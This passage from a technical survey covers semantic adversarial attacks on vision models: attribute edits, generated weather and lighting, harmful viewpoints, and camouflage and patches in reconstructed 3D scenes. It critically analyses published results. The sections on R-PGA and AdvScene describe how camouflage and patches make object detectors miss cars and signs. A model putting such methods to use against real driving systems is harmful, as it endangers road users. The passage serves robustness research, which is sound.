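Joshi and colleagues print the two scores in the opposite order, which would make the loss zero before the search had begun.

They report no check of the kind in the last step, but they acknowledge that attributes are hard to separate, a problem called entanglement. If more men than women wore glasses in the training photographs, the control for glasses might also make a face look more masculine, and "male" would then be a reasonable answer.

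### Glasses, noses and time of day

The classifier was right on 99.7% of ordinary test photographs. Joshi and colleagues attacked 500 of them with Fader Networks and with AttGAN, another attribute editor. They compared the gradient search with the most harmful of ten random settings. The table gives some of the resulting accuracies, in per cent:

| Generator and attributes | Gradient search | Ten random settings |
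| --- | --- | --- |
| Fader: eyeglasses | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Fader: age | 35.0 | 96.0 |
| Fader: nose shape | 14.0 | 90.0 |
| Fader: eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0 | 89.0 |
| Fader: age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0 | 81.0 |
| AttGAN: five attributes | 70.4 | 32.8 |
| AttGAN: six attributes | 39.4 | 40.4 |

Ten random values for nose shape fooled the classifier on only about 10% of the images, while the gradient search succeeded on about 86%. This gap is surprisingly large because ten random values of a single number should cover its range fairly well. Either the values that fool the classifier took up a tiny part of the range for most faces, or the random values came from a narrower range than the search could reach.

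The second explanation seems more likely. According to the longer preprint of *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, the search could set each Fader attribute anywhere between −3 and 3. The training labels recorded only whether an attribute was present, presumably as 0 or 1, so setting the nose attribute to 3 pushes it far beyond anything in the training data. The search did much worse with AttGAN, which Joshi and colleagues limited to values from −1 to 1. On five attributes, it missed many errors that ten random settings found.

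Strange images did not always cause errors, though. Joshi and colleagues show faces with severe artefacts that the classifier still labelled correctly.

Their comparison with pixel attacks is less useful. They let these attacks change each pixel by up to 1.74 on a scale from −1 to 1, which allows almost any image. Projected gradient descent still left accuracy at 26.2%, so their version probably searched poorly. The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy to zero.

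In the preprint, Joshi and colleagues also attacked a classifier of road objects by changing the lighting. They trained AttGAN on the time-of-day labels of a large set of driving images from Berkeley, then searched for a time of day that fooled the classifier. They show examples of cars that it mistook for trucks or traffic signs, but they give no success rate.

### Restricting the search to part of the code

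In *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019) tried to keep the label correct by letting the search change only part of the latent code. The generator they used, StyleGAN, uses some numbers in the code for coarse features of a face, such as pose, and others for fine features, mainly colours. The search changed only the numbers for fine features, which they assumed don't affect the label.

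To encode a photograph, they started from an average code and adjusted it until the generated image matched the photograph in both pixels and the features of a trained network. They then replaced the fine numbers with those of a random face and followed the gradient from there, changing no number by more than 0.03. If the classifier still gave the right answer, they tried another random face, up to five in total.

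Gowal and colleagues used the results to train classifiers and measured accuracy on ordinary photographs, so they report no success rate for the attack. A smile detector was right on 90.2% of photographs after ordinary training and 90.4% after training with random fine features. Training with the most harmful features raised this to 92.3%, about a fifth fewer errors than with random ones.

Colour probably doesn't affect whether somebody is smiling, but the fine numbers can also add make-up, which would change the right answer for a lipstick detector. Gowal and colleagues withheld the names of the other three attributes they tested, so readers can't judge whether the assumption holds for those.

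They also tested what happens when some kinds of image are rare in the generator's training data. They coloured handwritten digits red, green or blue, trained StyleGAN on them, and used its colours to train a simple classifier. In the test images, all three colours were equally common. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent:

| Digits used to train the generator | Random colours | Most harmful colours |
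| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced colours | 88.6 | 85.1 |
| 99% red | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| 99.9% red | 53.6 | 85.0 |

A generator trained almost entirely on red digits seldom produces a green one by chance, but a search can still find one. Search therefore has an advantage over random sampling when a dataset contains only a few images of foggy streets. It probably wouldn't help if the dataset contained none, because the generator would never have learned what fog looks like.

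### Learning light from pairs of photographs

A more direct way to control what a code means is to train the generator on pairs of images that differ only in the relevant respect. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, trained a generator g to turn one image of a pair into the other, using a code z for the difference between them. The attacker may then use any image in the set

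S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

They want the set to contain a close match for every real changed photograph, and they want random draws from the set to be likely to produce the real changes. They prove that a conditional variational autoencoder, the type of generator they use, has both properties if it is trained well enough.

Both properties can hold even if the set contains a few unrealistic images. A worst-case search may find exactly those images, just as it can find the flaws in a hand-built renderer.

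For lighting, Wong and Kolter used about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 different lights. The target networks had to label the material at each point of the image. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, first under ordinary changes of light and then under the most harmful light within three limits on the code:

| Training | Ordinary changes | ε = 7.35 | ε = 8.81 | ε = 17 |
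| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed light | 37.2 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 14.9 |
| Real photographs under all lights | 45.2 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 27.1 |
| Random generated light | 41.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| Most harmful generated light | 41.7 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.4 |

Adversarial light cut the accuracy of the network trained under one light by more than half. Training with adversarial light gave the best protection against it, but the test used the same generator as the training, so the network may partly have learned to handle that generator's peculiarities. Under ordinary changes of light, training on the real photographs worked better than adversarial training by 3.5 points. The worst score over the 25 real photographs of each scene would be a fairer test of robustness, because it doesn't depend on the generator.

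Like the weather parameter of Jain and colleagues, the limits have no physical unit. In another experiment, on blur, weather and other image faults, Wong and Kolter set the limits at 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 so that 25%, 50% and 75% of the codes of real examples fell inside. This gives the limits a statistical meaning and is less arbitrary than choosing step sizes by eye, but it makes them depend on how severe the collected examples were.

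Image pairs are also hard to collect. A photographer can light a room in 25 ways within minutes, but the cars on a street will have moved between a photograph taken in sunshine and one taken in fog.

### Diffusion models

Most recent attacks use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. In the common method, described in the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), the attacker runs this process in reverse to find a noisy code that reproduces the photograph, uses the classifier's loss to change the code, and generates the image again. An extra loss term helps preserve the layout. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) avoids the many denoising steps by changing the image's compressed code in the autoencoder, the part of a diffusion model that compresses and restores images.

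These attacks change whatever fools the classifier, which may not be the light or the weather. The generator's codes are also sensitive, and *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) notes that existing methods often fail to preserve what the original image showed.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, made the controls more specific. Their attacker places several lights in the image, each with a position (xᵢ, yᵢ), an intensity Iᵢ and a radius rᵢ. The total light at a point p is

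F(p) = Σ Iᵢ exp(−‖p − (xᵢ, yᵢ)‖² / 2rᵢ²).

IC-Light, a diffusion model for relighting, then redraws the photograph to match. Because the method treats IC-Light as non-differentiable, it searches with an evolution strategy. The search favours settings that lower the target's confidence in the right label, and penalises large visible changes and lights placed too close together. It targeted versions of CLIP, such as OpenCLIP, and the paper reports that the resulting images also worsened the performance of models that answer questions about images, such as LLaVA-1.6.

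The four numbers are much easier to interpret than a latent code, but they describe bright patches in a flat image. They don't include a light's distance from the camera, so the attacker can't put a light behind a tree and compute the tree's shadow. Instead, IC-Light generates the shadows from what it learned in training.

*AUTHENTICATION* (2025) uses text to control the weather and vegetation. Its diffusion model repaints part of an image to match a prompt, such as an autumn scene with yellow foliage, while the search steers it towards images that make an object detector fail. Other prompts describe fog, snow, glaring sun or night. A prompt can describe leaves hanging in front of a car, but it can't control how many there are or guarantee that the car will stay the same.

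Editors that follow written instructions have a similar weakness. *VIBE* (2026), which introduces such an editor, reports that existing methods differ greatly in how much they accidentally alter faces, backgrounds and lighting. Edits that change the whole image, as a change of weather usually does, are among the hardest to control.

### New weather in a driving simulator

*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combined generated weather with a conventional simulator. A generator redraws the car's camera image, and the driving system steers according to the redrawn image. The simulator then carries out the steering command and computes how the car moves.

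They tried three ways of redrawing the image:

- Instruction editing changes the whole image according to a command such as "change season to autumn".
- Inpainting keeps the pixels of the road and repaints everything else.
- Inpainting with refinement then reworks the whole image, guided by the edges in the original, so that the road matches its new surroundings.

Diffusion models take seconds per image and may make consecutive frames look quite different. Baresi and colleagues therefore used the models' output to train a faster network for each condition and method. This makes the scenery more consistent between frames, but each network produces one fixed condition, so a tester can't use it to search for the most harmful density of fog.

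A generator can also produce the whole video. DriveGAN generates a continuous stream of driving images and has to learn from examples how cars move. Baresi and colleagues consider such systems unsuitable for finding crashes because the training data contains no crashes.

### How often the edit changed the road

The label in these tests is the correct steering, so an edit that bends the road makes the label wrong. Baresi and colleagues checked for this automatically, using a segmentation network to mark the road in the original and edited images. An edit failed if the similarity score between the two marked roads was below 0.9. Between 52% and 99% of the generated images passed. Inpainting, which copies the road, did best.

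To check the checker, they showed people 54 pairs of images that had passed and 54 that had failed, and asked whether the road was the same. They counted an answer only if at least two thirds of the participants agreed:

| Automatic check | People: same road | People: different road | No agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | 48 | 3 | 3 |
| Failed | 16 | 20 | 18 |

Baresi and colleagues report that the check wrongly accepted 3% of images, or 3 of the 87 pairs on which people agreed. But a tester uses only images that pass. People agreed on 51 of those, and 3 of the 51, or about 6%, had a different road. The check also rejected many good images, so the true share of images with altered roads was probably well below half, even for the worst method.

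Even a perfect check of the road's shape would miss some problems. Baresi and colleagues excluded snow because it makes a road slippery, which may change the right steering even when the road's shape stays the same. However, they kept "winter", and a generator may well add snow to a winter scene. The check also doesn't cover cars and signs. That is acceptable for a system that only keeps to its lane, but a test of a car detector would need to confirm that every car was still there.

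Inpainting can preserve the road too well and leave a daylit road in a night scene. People rated the refined images more realistic than plain inpainting, and both more realistic than instruction editing. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a more general framework for such human evaluations and applies it to three diffusion attacks, with 50 annotations for each.

### Failures caused by unrealistic images

Across 108 simulations with four lane-keeping systems, the edited images led to 600 failures, 20 times as many as the simulator's own conditions. The least realistic method caused the most failures. For DAVE-2, one of the four systems, instruction editing led to 107 crashes or departures from the road, while plain inpainting led to 12.

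Baresi and colleagues suggest that the less realistic images may have misled the driving systems. The instruction edits were also further from the training images, so they may have been harder. Either way, the 600 failures are poor evidence of how these systems would handle real dust storms or forests. Inpainting gives a more cautious estimate, though it makes the test easier by leaving the road untouched.

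They also tested InterFuser in CARLA and found 25 red-light violations and three collisions that earlier tests had missed. The violations need particularly careful checking. A traffic light covers only a few pixels, so a generator could easily dim it or change its colour, and driving past a light that the generator has turned green is not an error.

Edited images may be more useful for training, where an occasional wrong label does less harm. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) added generated weather to the training images of two types of detector, Faster R-CNN and YOLO. Both then lost less accuracy in bad weather in CARLA. On real driving images, Faster R-CNN benefited most, and its performance varied less between weather conditions than when it was trained only on clear weather.

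## Scenes reconstructed from photographs and scenes from game engines

An image generator that changes the weather may also bend the road or recolour a traffic light. This is less likely in a 3D scene, where objects keep their shapes and positions when the light changes. To avoid modelling such a scene by hand, a tester can reconstruct a real place from photographs or use a scene that artists have already built for a game engine.

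### How photographs become a scene

The two main methods of reconstruction are neural radiance fields (NeRFs) and Gaussian splatting. Both start from photographs taken from many angles, and both compute a pixel by adding up what lies along its line of sight:

pixel colour = Σ Tᵢ aᵢ cᵢ.

Here cᵢ is the colour of one small part of the scene, aᵢ is its opacity, and Tᵢ is the share of its light that nearer parts let through. In a NeRF, a neural network outputs the colour and density at any point. Gaussian splatting uses many soft blobs, each with its own position, shape, opacity and colour. Training adjusts the network or the blobs until the rendered images match the photographs. If a blob of brightness 1 and opacity 0.6 is in front of a solid wall of brightness 0.5, the pixel's brightness is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. This value changes smoothly with each colour and opacity, so the rendering is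 differentiable. The blobs' soft edges also help when one surface moves in front of another, because a moving blob covers a pixel gradually.

Ordinary versions of both methods keep the lighting from the time of capture as part of the scene. A matt surface with reflectance 0.8 in light of strength 0.5 looks the same as one with reflectance 0.4 in light of strength 1, and an ordinary reconstruction stores 0.4 as the surface's colour in either case. A shadow on the road becomes a dark patch that stays there at any time of day. The stored colours can vary with the viewing direction, so highlights may move with the camera, but the scene has no separate sun that an attacker could move.

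### Harmful viewpoints of real objects

An attacker can still move the camera. Dong, Ruan and colleagues did this with NeRFs in *ViewFool* (2022), which extended the search for harmful poses to real objects. They first tested the method on 100 downloaded 3D models, reconstructing each from 100 images.

A NeRF is differentiable, but its gradient can take too much memory to compute. Rendering a 400-by-400-pixel image with 128 points per line of sight takes about 20 million evaluations of the network, and storing them for backpropagation would take more than 300 gigabytes. Dong and colleagues therefore used an evolution strategy, rendering 50 viewpoints in each of 100 steps, or 5,000 per object.

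They searched for a whole region of harmful viewpoints, because nobody can place a real camera exactly and an error at a single viewpoint might come from a flaw in the NeRF. The search maximised

average loss over the region + λ × entropy of the region,

where the entropy grows as the region spreads out. Raising λ from 0 to 0.01 increased the standard deviation of one camera angle from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees.

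At the centre of the region, ResNet-50 misclassified 98% of the reconstructed objects and 91% of the original models. Without the entropy term, these figures were 96% and 87%. The differences between the results with and without the term are only two and four objects out of 100, so they could be due to chance. ResNet-50 also misclassified about 19% of ordinary views, so not all these errors are due to the search.

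Viewpoints from the region the search found caused errors 89% of the time, compared with 54% for random viewpoints. The search was useful for finding a region where errors are common, but a few random viewpoints would probably have been enough to find a single error for most objects.

Dong and colleagues then photographed eight real objects with a phone, again taking 100 pictures of each, and filmed them from around the harmful viewpoint. ResNet-50 misclassified between 81% and 100% of the video frames for seven of the objects, and none for the eighth, an orange. An orange looks much the same from every side, so changing the viewpoint doesn't help an attacker much.

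Ruan (2023) notes in *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* that the method describes only one region per object and is too slow for adversarial training. The only sensor attack in the survey by Hull and colleagues also uses NeRFs. It rotated the camera around reconstructed faces to find views from which one person is mistaken for another.

### Separating the surface from the light

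Relightable splatting gives each blob a surface colour that does not depend on the light, called the albedo, as well as values for how rough and how metallic it is. The light comes from a separate environment map that all the blobs share. For a point on the surface, the light that reaches the camera is

L_out = ∫ f(ω, v) L_in(ω) (ω · n) dω,

where L_in(ω) is the light arriving from direction ω, n is the direction the surface faces, and v is the direction of the camera. The function f describes how the surface reflects light and depends on the albedo, roughness and metallic value.

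Because the whole surface shares the same light, training can estimate light and material separately. If two matt patches face the same way in the open, they receive the same light, so any difference in brightness must come from the albedo. If a bright spot moves across the surface as the camera moves, it is probably a reflection. Some ambiguity remains, because doubling all the albedos and halving the light would produce the same photographs. Once training has found a plausible split, the renderer can relight the object with a new environment map.

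### Camouflage that has to survive changing light

*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used relightable splatting to compute camouflage that hides a car from detectors. With ordinary splatting, the attack could change the colour a blob shows in each direction, so the camouflage looked different from each side, as no real paint could. Changing only the albedo solves this problem.

They could not separate materials from light across an entire outdoor scene. The edges of the scene appeared in too few photographs, and errors in shape, material and light made one another worse until the reconstruction failed. So they reconstructed only the car and used an image-translation network to redraw the background in matching light. The network was trained on 21,600 image pairs from CARLA, so the method still depended on a hand-built world.

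At each step, the attack chooses a camera position and an environment map, renders the car, and changes the albedo to lower the detector's confidence. It keeps a score sᵢ for each combination of camera and light, which is a running average of how well the detector still finds the car. The probability of choosing a combination is

P(i) = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ).

With τ = 1, as in the experiments, a combination whose score is higher by 1 comes up 2.7 times as often.

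This search favours light in which the detector works well, because that is where the camouflage needs improvement. Although it resembles a search for adversarial lighting, the means of attack is the camouflage, which has to work in that light.

Lou and colleagues computed the camouflage against the detector Yolo-V3 and tested it on 4,320 CARLA images with six kinds of weather, including fog. The table gives the average precision for cars on a scale from 0 to 100, where a box has to overlap the true one by at least half:

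| Detector | Original car | Camouflaged car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yolo-V3 | 52.5 | 2.3 |
| YoloX | 74.0 | 3.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 57.1 | 2.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 62.7 | 5.7 |
| Deformable-DETR | 58.8 | 2.1 |
| PVT | 73.1 | 25.2 |
| DINO | 89.9 | 74.2 |
| GLIP | 93.9 | 67.5 |

The camouflage transferred well to most of the older detectors but much less well to DINO and GLIP, which Lou and colleagues describe as foundation models. A camouflage computed directly against DINO or GLIP might work better, but Lou and colleagues report no such test.

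Separating material from light, which makes relighting possible, lowered the average score over the first six detectors from 12.6 to 6.8. The car was reconstructed from CARLA images to allow a fair comparison with earlier methods, so these results do not show how well the method works from photographs.

They also printed the camouflage on stickers and put them on a 1:24-scale toy Audi. Yolo-V3 scored 30.3 on the camouflaged toy in strong light, 18.5 in normal light and 36.4 in low light. An earlier camouflage, GCAC, did almost as well in normal light, where the detector scored 23.5, but in low light the detector scored 81.5. Camouflage that works in one light may therefore fail in another.

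The car without camouflage scored 90.9, 91.3 and 91.7, so changing the light alone had almost no effect on the detector. This is weak evidence about whether lighting can harm detection in general, because the test covered only three lighting conditions and a toy car at most half a metre away.

### Fixed patches in reconstructed places

Most patch attacks start from one view of an object. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) tests how well these patches work from other positions in a real place. It takes a patch that an existing method has computed for one view and inserts it into a splatted reconstruction of the place. It does this by recolouring the blobs on the target surface and adding new ones for fine detail, with penalties that keep the patch attached to the surface and the rest of the scene unchanged. The patch then stays fixed while the camera moves.

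To check the reconstructions, Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven real objects, such as a stop sign and a laptop. They photographed the objects and rendered the reconstructions from the same positions. They also tested a common shortcut, which transforms the flat patch to suit each view and pastes it onto the image. The table gives some of the success rates in per cent:

| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | Reconstruction | Pasted patch |
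| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
| All | All | 45.3 | 46.0 | 51.7 |

The reconstruction was much better than the pasted patch at close range and steep angles. But the overall rates of 45.3% and 46.0%, which Yuan and Zhang report as 99.3% consistency, are so close partly because errors largely cancelled. The reconstruction gave rates that were too high beyond 3 metres and too low in several closer groups. Similar averages also don't show that the classifier gave the same answer on each matching pair of images. With only seven objects, some groups may consist mainly of one or two, which could explain why steep views worked so much better at 1–3 metres than at closer range.

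They then tested patches in 59 reconstructions of single objects and 28 street scenes from Waymo's driving data. Success was highest near the original view and usually fell as the camera moved away. Patches optimised for one fixed view hardly worked from others. Varying the size, angle and perspective during optimisation helped substantially, but adding only blur and noise did not. The street results need more caution because the reconstruction had already overestimated success at 3 metres, and road signs are usually much further than that from a car.

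*AdvScene* varies the camera's position, direction and zoom, but the light and weather stay as they were during capture. Yuan and Zhang leave lighting, shadows and weather, among other factors, for later work.

### A game engine with a second renderer

Unlike these reconstructions, the game engine that CARLA runs on, Unreal Engine, has adjustable sunlight, rain, fog and snow. Artists have also built city and park scenes for it, with streets and trees. But it outputs finished images without recording how each pixel depends on the settings. Differentiating with respect to some settings would also be awkward. For example, the number of raindrops changes in whole steps, and each new drop appears suddenly.

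*UnDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) combines the Unreal game engine with the differentiable renderer Mitsuba. It compares this system with seven Unreal-based simulators and dataset generators, including CARLA, and reports that none can compute gradients even for an object's texture. An earlier tool, *REVAMP* (Hull, Wang and Chau, 2023), computed adversarial textures in a differentiable renderer under chosen lighting and camera positions, but did not use a game engine.

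An attack with *UnDREAM* repeats four steps:

1. Unreal renders the scene with the current texture T, in weather that the user has chosen.
2. The target network processes the image, and backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss for each pixel.
3. A Mitsuba scene with the same object and camera positions converts this into a gradient for the texture.
4. The attack updates the texture and puts it back into Unreal.

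In the notation used for other scene attacks, the gradient is

∇_T L ≈ J_Mᵀ ∇ₓL(x_U),

where x_U is Unreal's image and J_M is Mitsuba's Jacobian for the texture. The result is only approximate because the two factors come from different renderers. Phute and colleagues describe how they copy the positions and orientations of the camera and objects into Mitsuba, but not the sun, rain or trees. Suppose Unreal puts part of the object in shadow, where a texture change has a third of the effect it has in Mitsuba. The gradient for that part is then three times too large, though its sign is still right. If a tree hides that part in Unreal, the true gradient is zero and Mitsuba's is wrong.

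As with the Neural Mesh Renderer, these mistakes only make the search less efficient, because Unreal renders each new texture before it reaches the network. However, the same design can't provide a gradient for the weather, because Mitsuba can't compute how a pixel responds to rain that its scene doesn't contain.

Phute and colleagues attacked DETR, a detector, in a scene with a person walking through a park. Without the attack, both classification accuracy and mAP were 100. The table gives the scores afterwards:

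| Attack | Limit on texture change | Classification accuracy (%) | mAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.78 | 23.8 | 29.5 |
| Projected gradient descent | 1.00 | 9.5 | 14.3 |
| Auto-PGD | 0.78 | 28.5 | 33.7 |
| Auto-PGD | 1.00 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

Auto-PGD is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. A limit of 1.00 presumably allows any texture, so the large drop isn't surprising. The accuracies would fit a test on only 21 frames, with two, five or six correct answers. The table shows that the system works, but not that the second renderer improves attacks, because Phute and colleagues give no scores for a texture computed outside the simulator. They show the scenes in sun, rain and darkness but don't report how well the texture works in each.

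### What a gradient for weather would need

None of these systems differentiates through weather or foliage:

| System | What the attack changes | Role of light and weather |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *ViewFool* | Camera position | Fixed during capture |
| *AdvScene* | A patch, computed before the test | Fixed during capture |
| *R-PGA* | Surface colour of a car | Light varies so that the camouflage survives it |
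| *UnDREAM* | Texture of an object | The user sets them |

The closest case is *VIPA* (2026), which attacks with a pattern of light from a projector. It uses a splatted scene that separates materials from the projector's light and the surrounding light, and aims for one pattern that fools several classifiers from several viewpoints. An attacker can bring a projector to a scene, but the method doesn't test a network against different skies. *Light as Deception* (2025) optimises the colour and direction of more ordinary light, but it relights single images with a generator instead of using a reconstructed scene.

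*R-PGA* already contains much of what a lighting attack on a car would need. Its reflection formula depends on both the albedo and the incoming light, so an attacker could keep the albedo fixed and differentiate with respect to the light. The attack would have to limit the environment map to plausible skies, perhaps with a model that has few parameters. The background would still come from a network that learned its lighting in CARLA. Extending the attack to a whole street would require separating materials from light, which did not work for Lou and colleagues in outdoor scenes.

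Fog is easier because it needs only the depth of each pixel. *WeatherCity* (2026), a system for changing the weather in splatted street scenes, gives fog an adjustable density and colour. It is not an attack, but its fog has a simple derivative. By Koschmieder's law, a pixel's brightness I changes with the fog density β at the rate

∂I/∂β = D e^(−βD)(A − J),

where D is again the distance, and A and J are the brightness of the fog and of the object in clear air. With a visibility of 100 metres, β is about 0.03. If the fog has brightness 0.8 and a car 50 metres away has brightness 0.2, the derivative is about 6.7. Raising β by 0.001 cuts the visibility to about 97 metres and brightens the car by about 0.007. For objects of equal brightness, the effect is greatest at about 33 metres. Nearby objects have little fog in front of them, while distant ones have already almost disappeared.

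This covers only the fog between the camera and the object. As with snow or rain drawn into existing images, the light and surfaces in the rest of the scene would have to change too. *WeatherCity* learns partly from photographs that an image editor has changed to show different weather, so some of the editor's mistakes could end up in the scene.

To change foliage, an attacker would need leaves and branches that can be moved separately from the rest of the scene. When a branch moves aside, the renderer has to show what was behind it, which the camera may never have recorded. Gradients would be easy to compute for the transparency of the leaf blobs, but making the blobs more transparent would produce see-through leaves rather than fewer leaves.

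With only a few weather controls, a tester can manage without any of these gradients, as in the searches over poses.

### What people still have to do

Reconstruction removes the need to model each object or place, but each one must still be photographed. At *ViewFool*'s rate of 100 photographs per object, ten objects for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take a million photographs. If each object took half an hour, one person would need about three years, roughly half the earlier estimate for finding and checking 3D models. The half hour is a guess, and it would be much too short for jellyfish or buildings. Existing recordings can save some of this work, as they did for the 87 scenes in *AdvScene*, but reconstructions are poor for places that appear in only a few photographs.

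Ordinary splatting keeps the light from the original photographs, so showing 50 streets in six kinds of light would take 300 captures. If relighting worked for whole streets, 50 would be enough. With a game engine, somebody has to build or download 50 scenes, but can then use the same rain and fog effects in all of them with some adjustment. The engine can also replace the trees, whereas a street captured in June has to be photographed again in winter to show bare trees.
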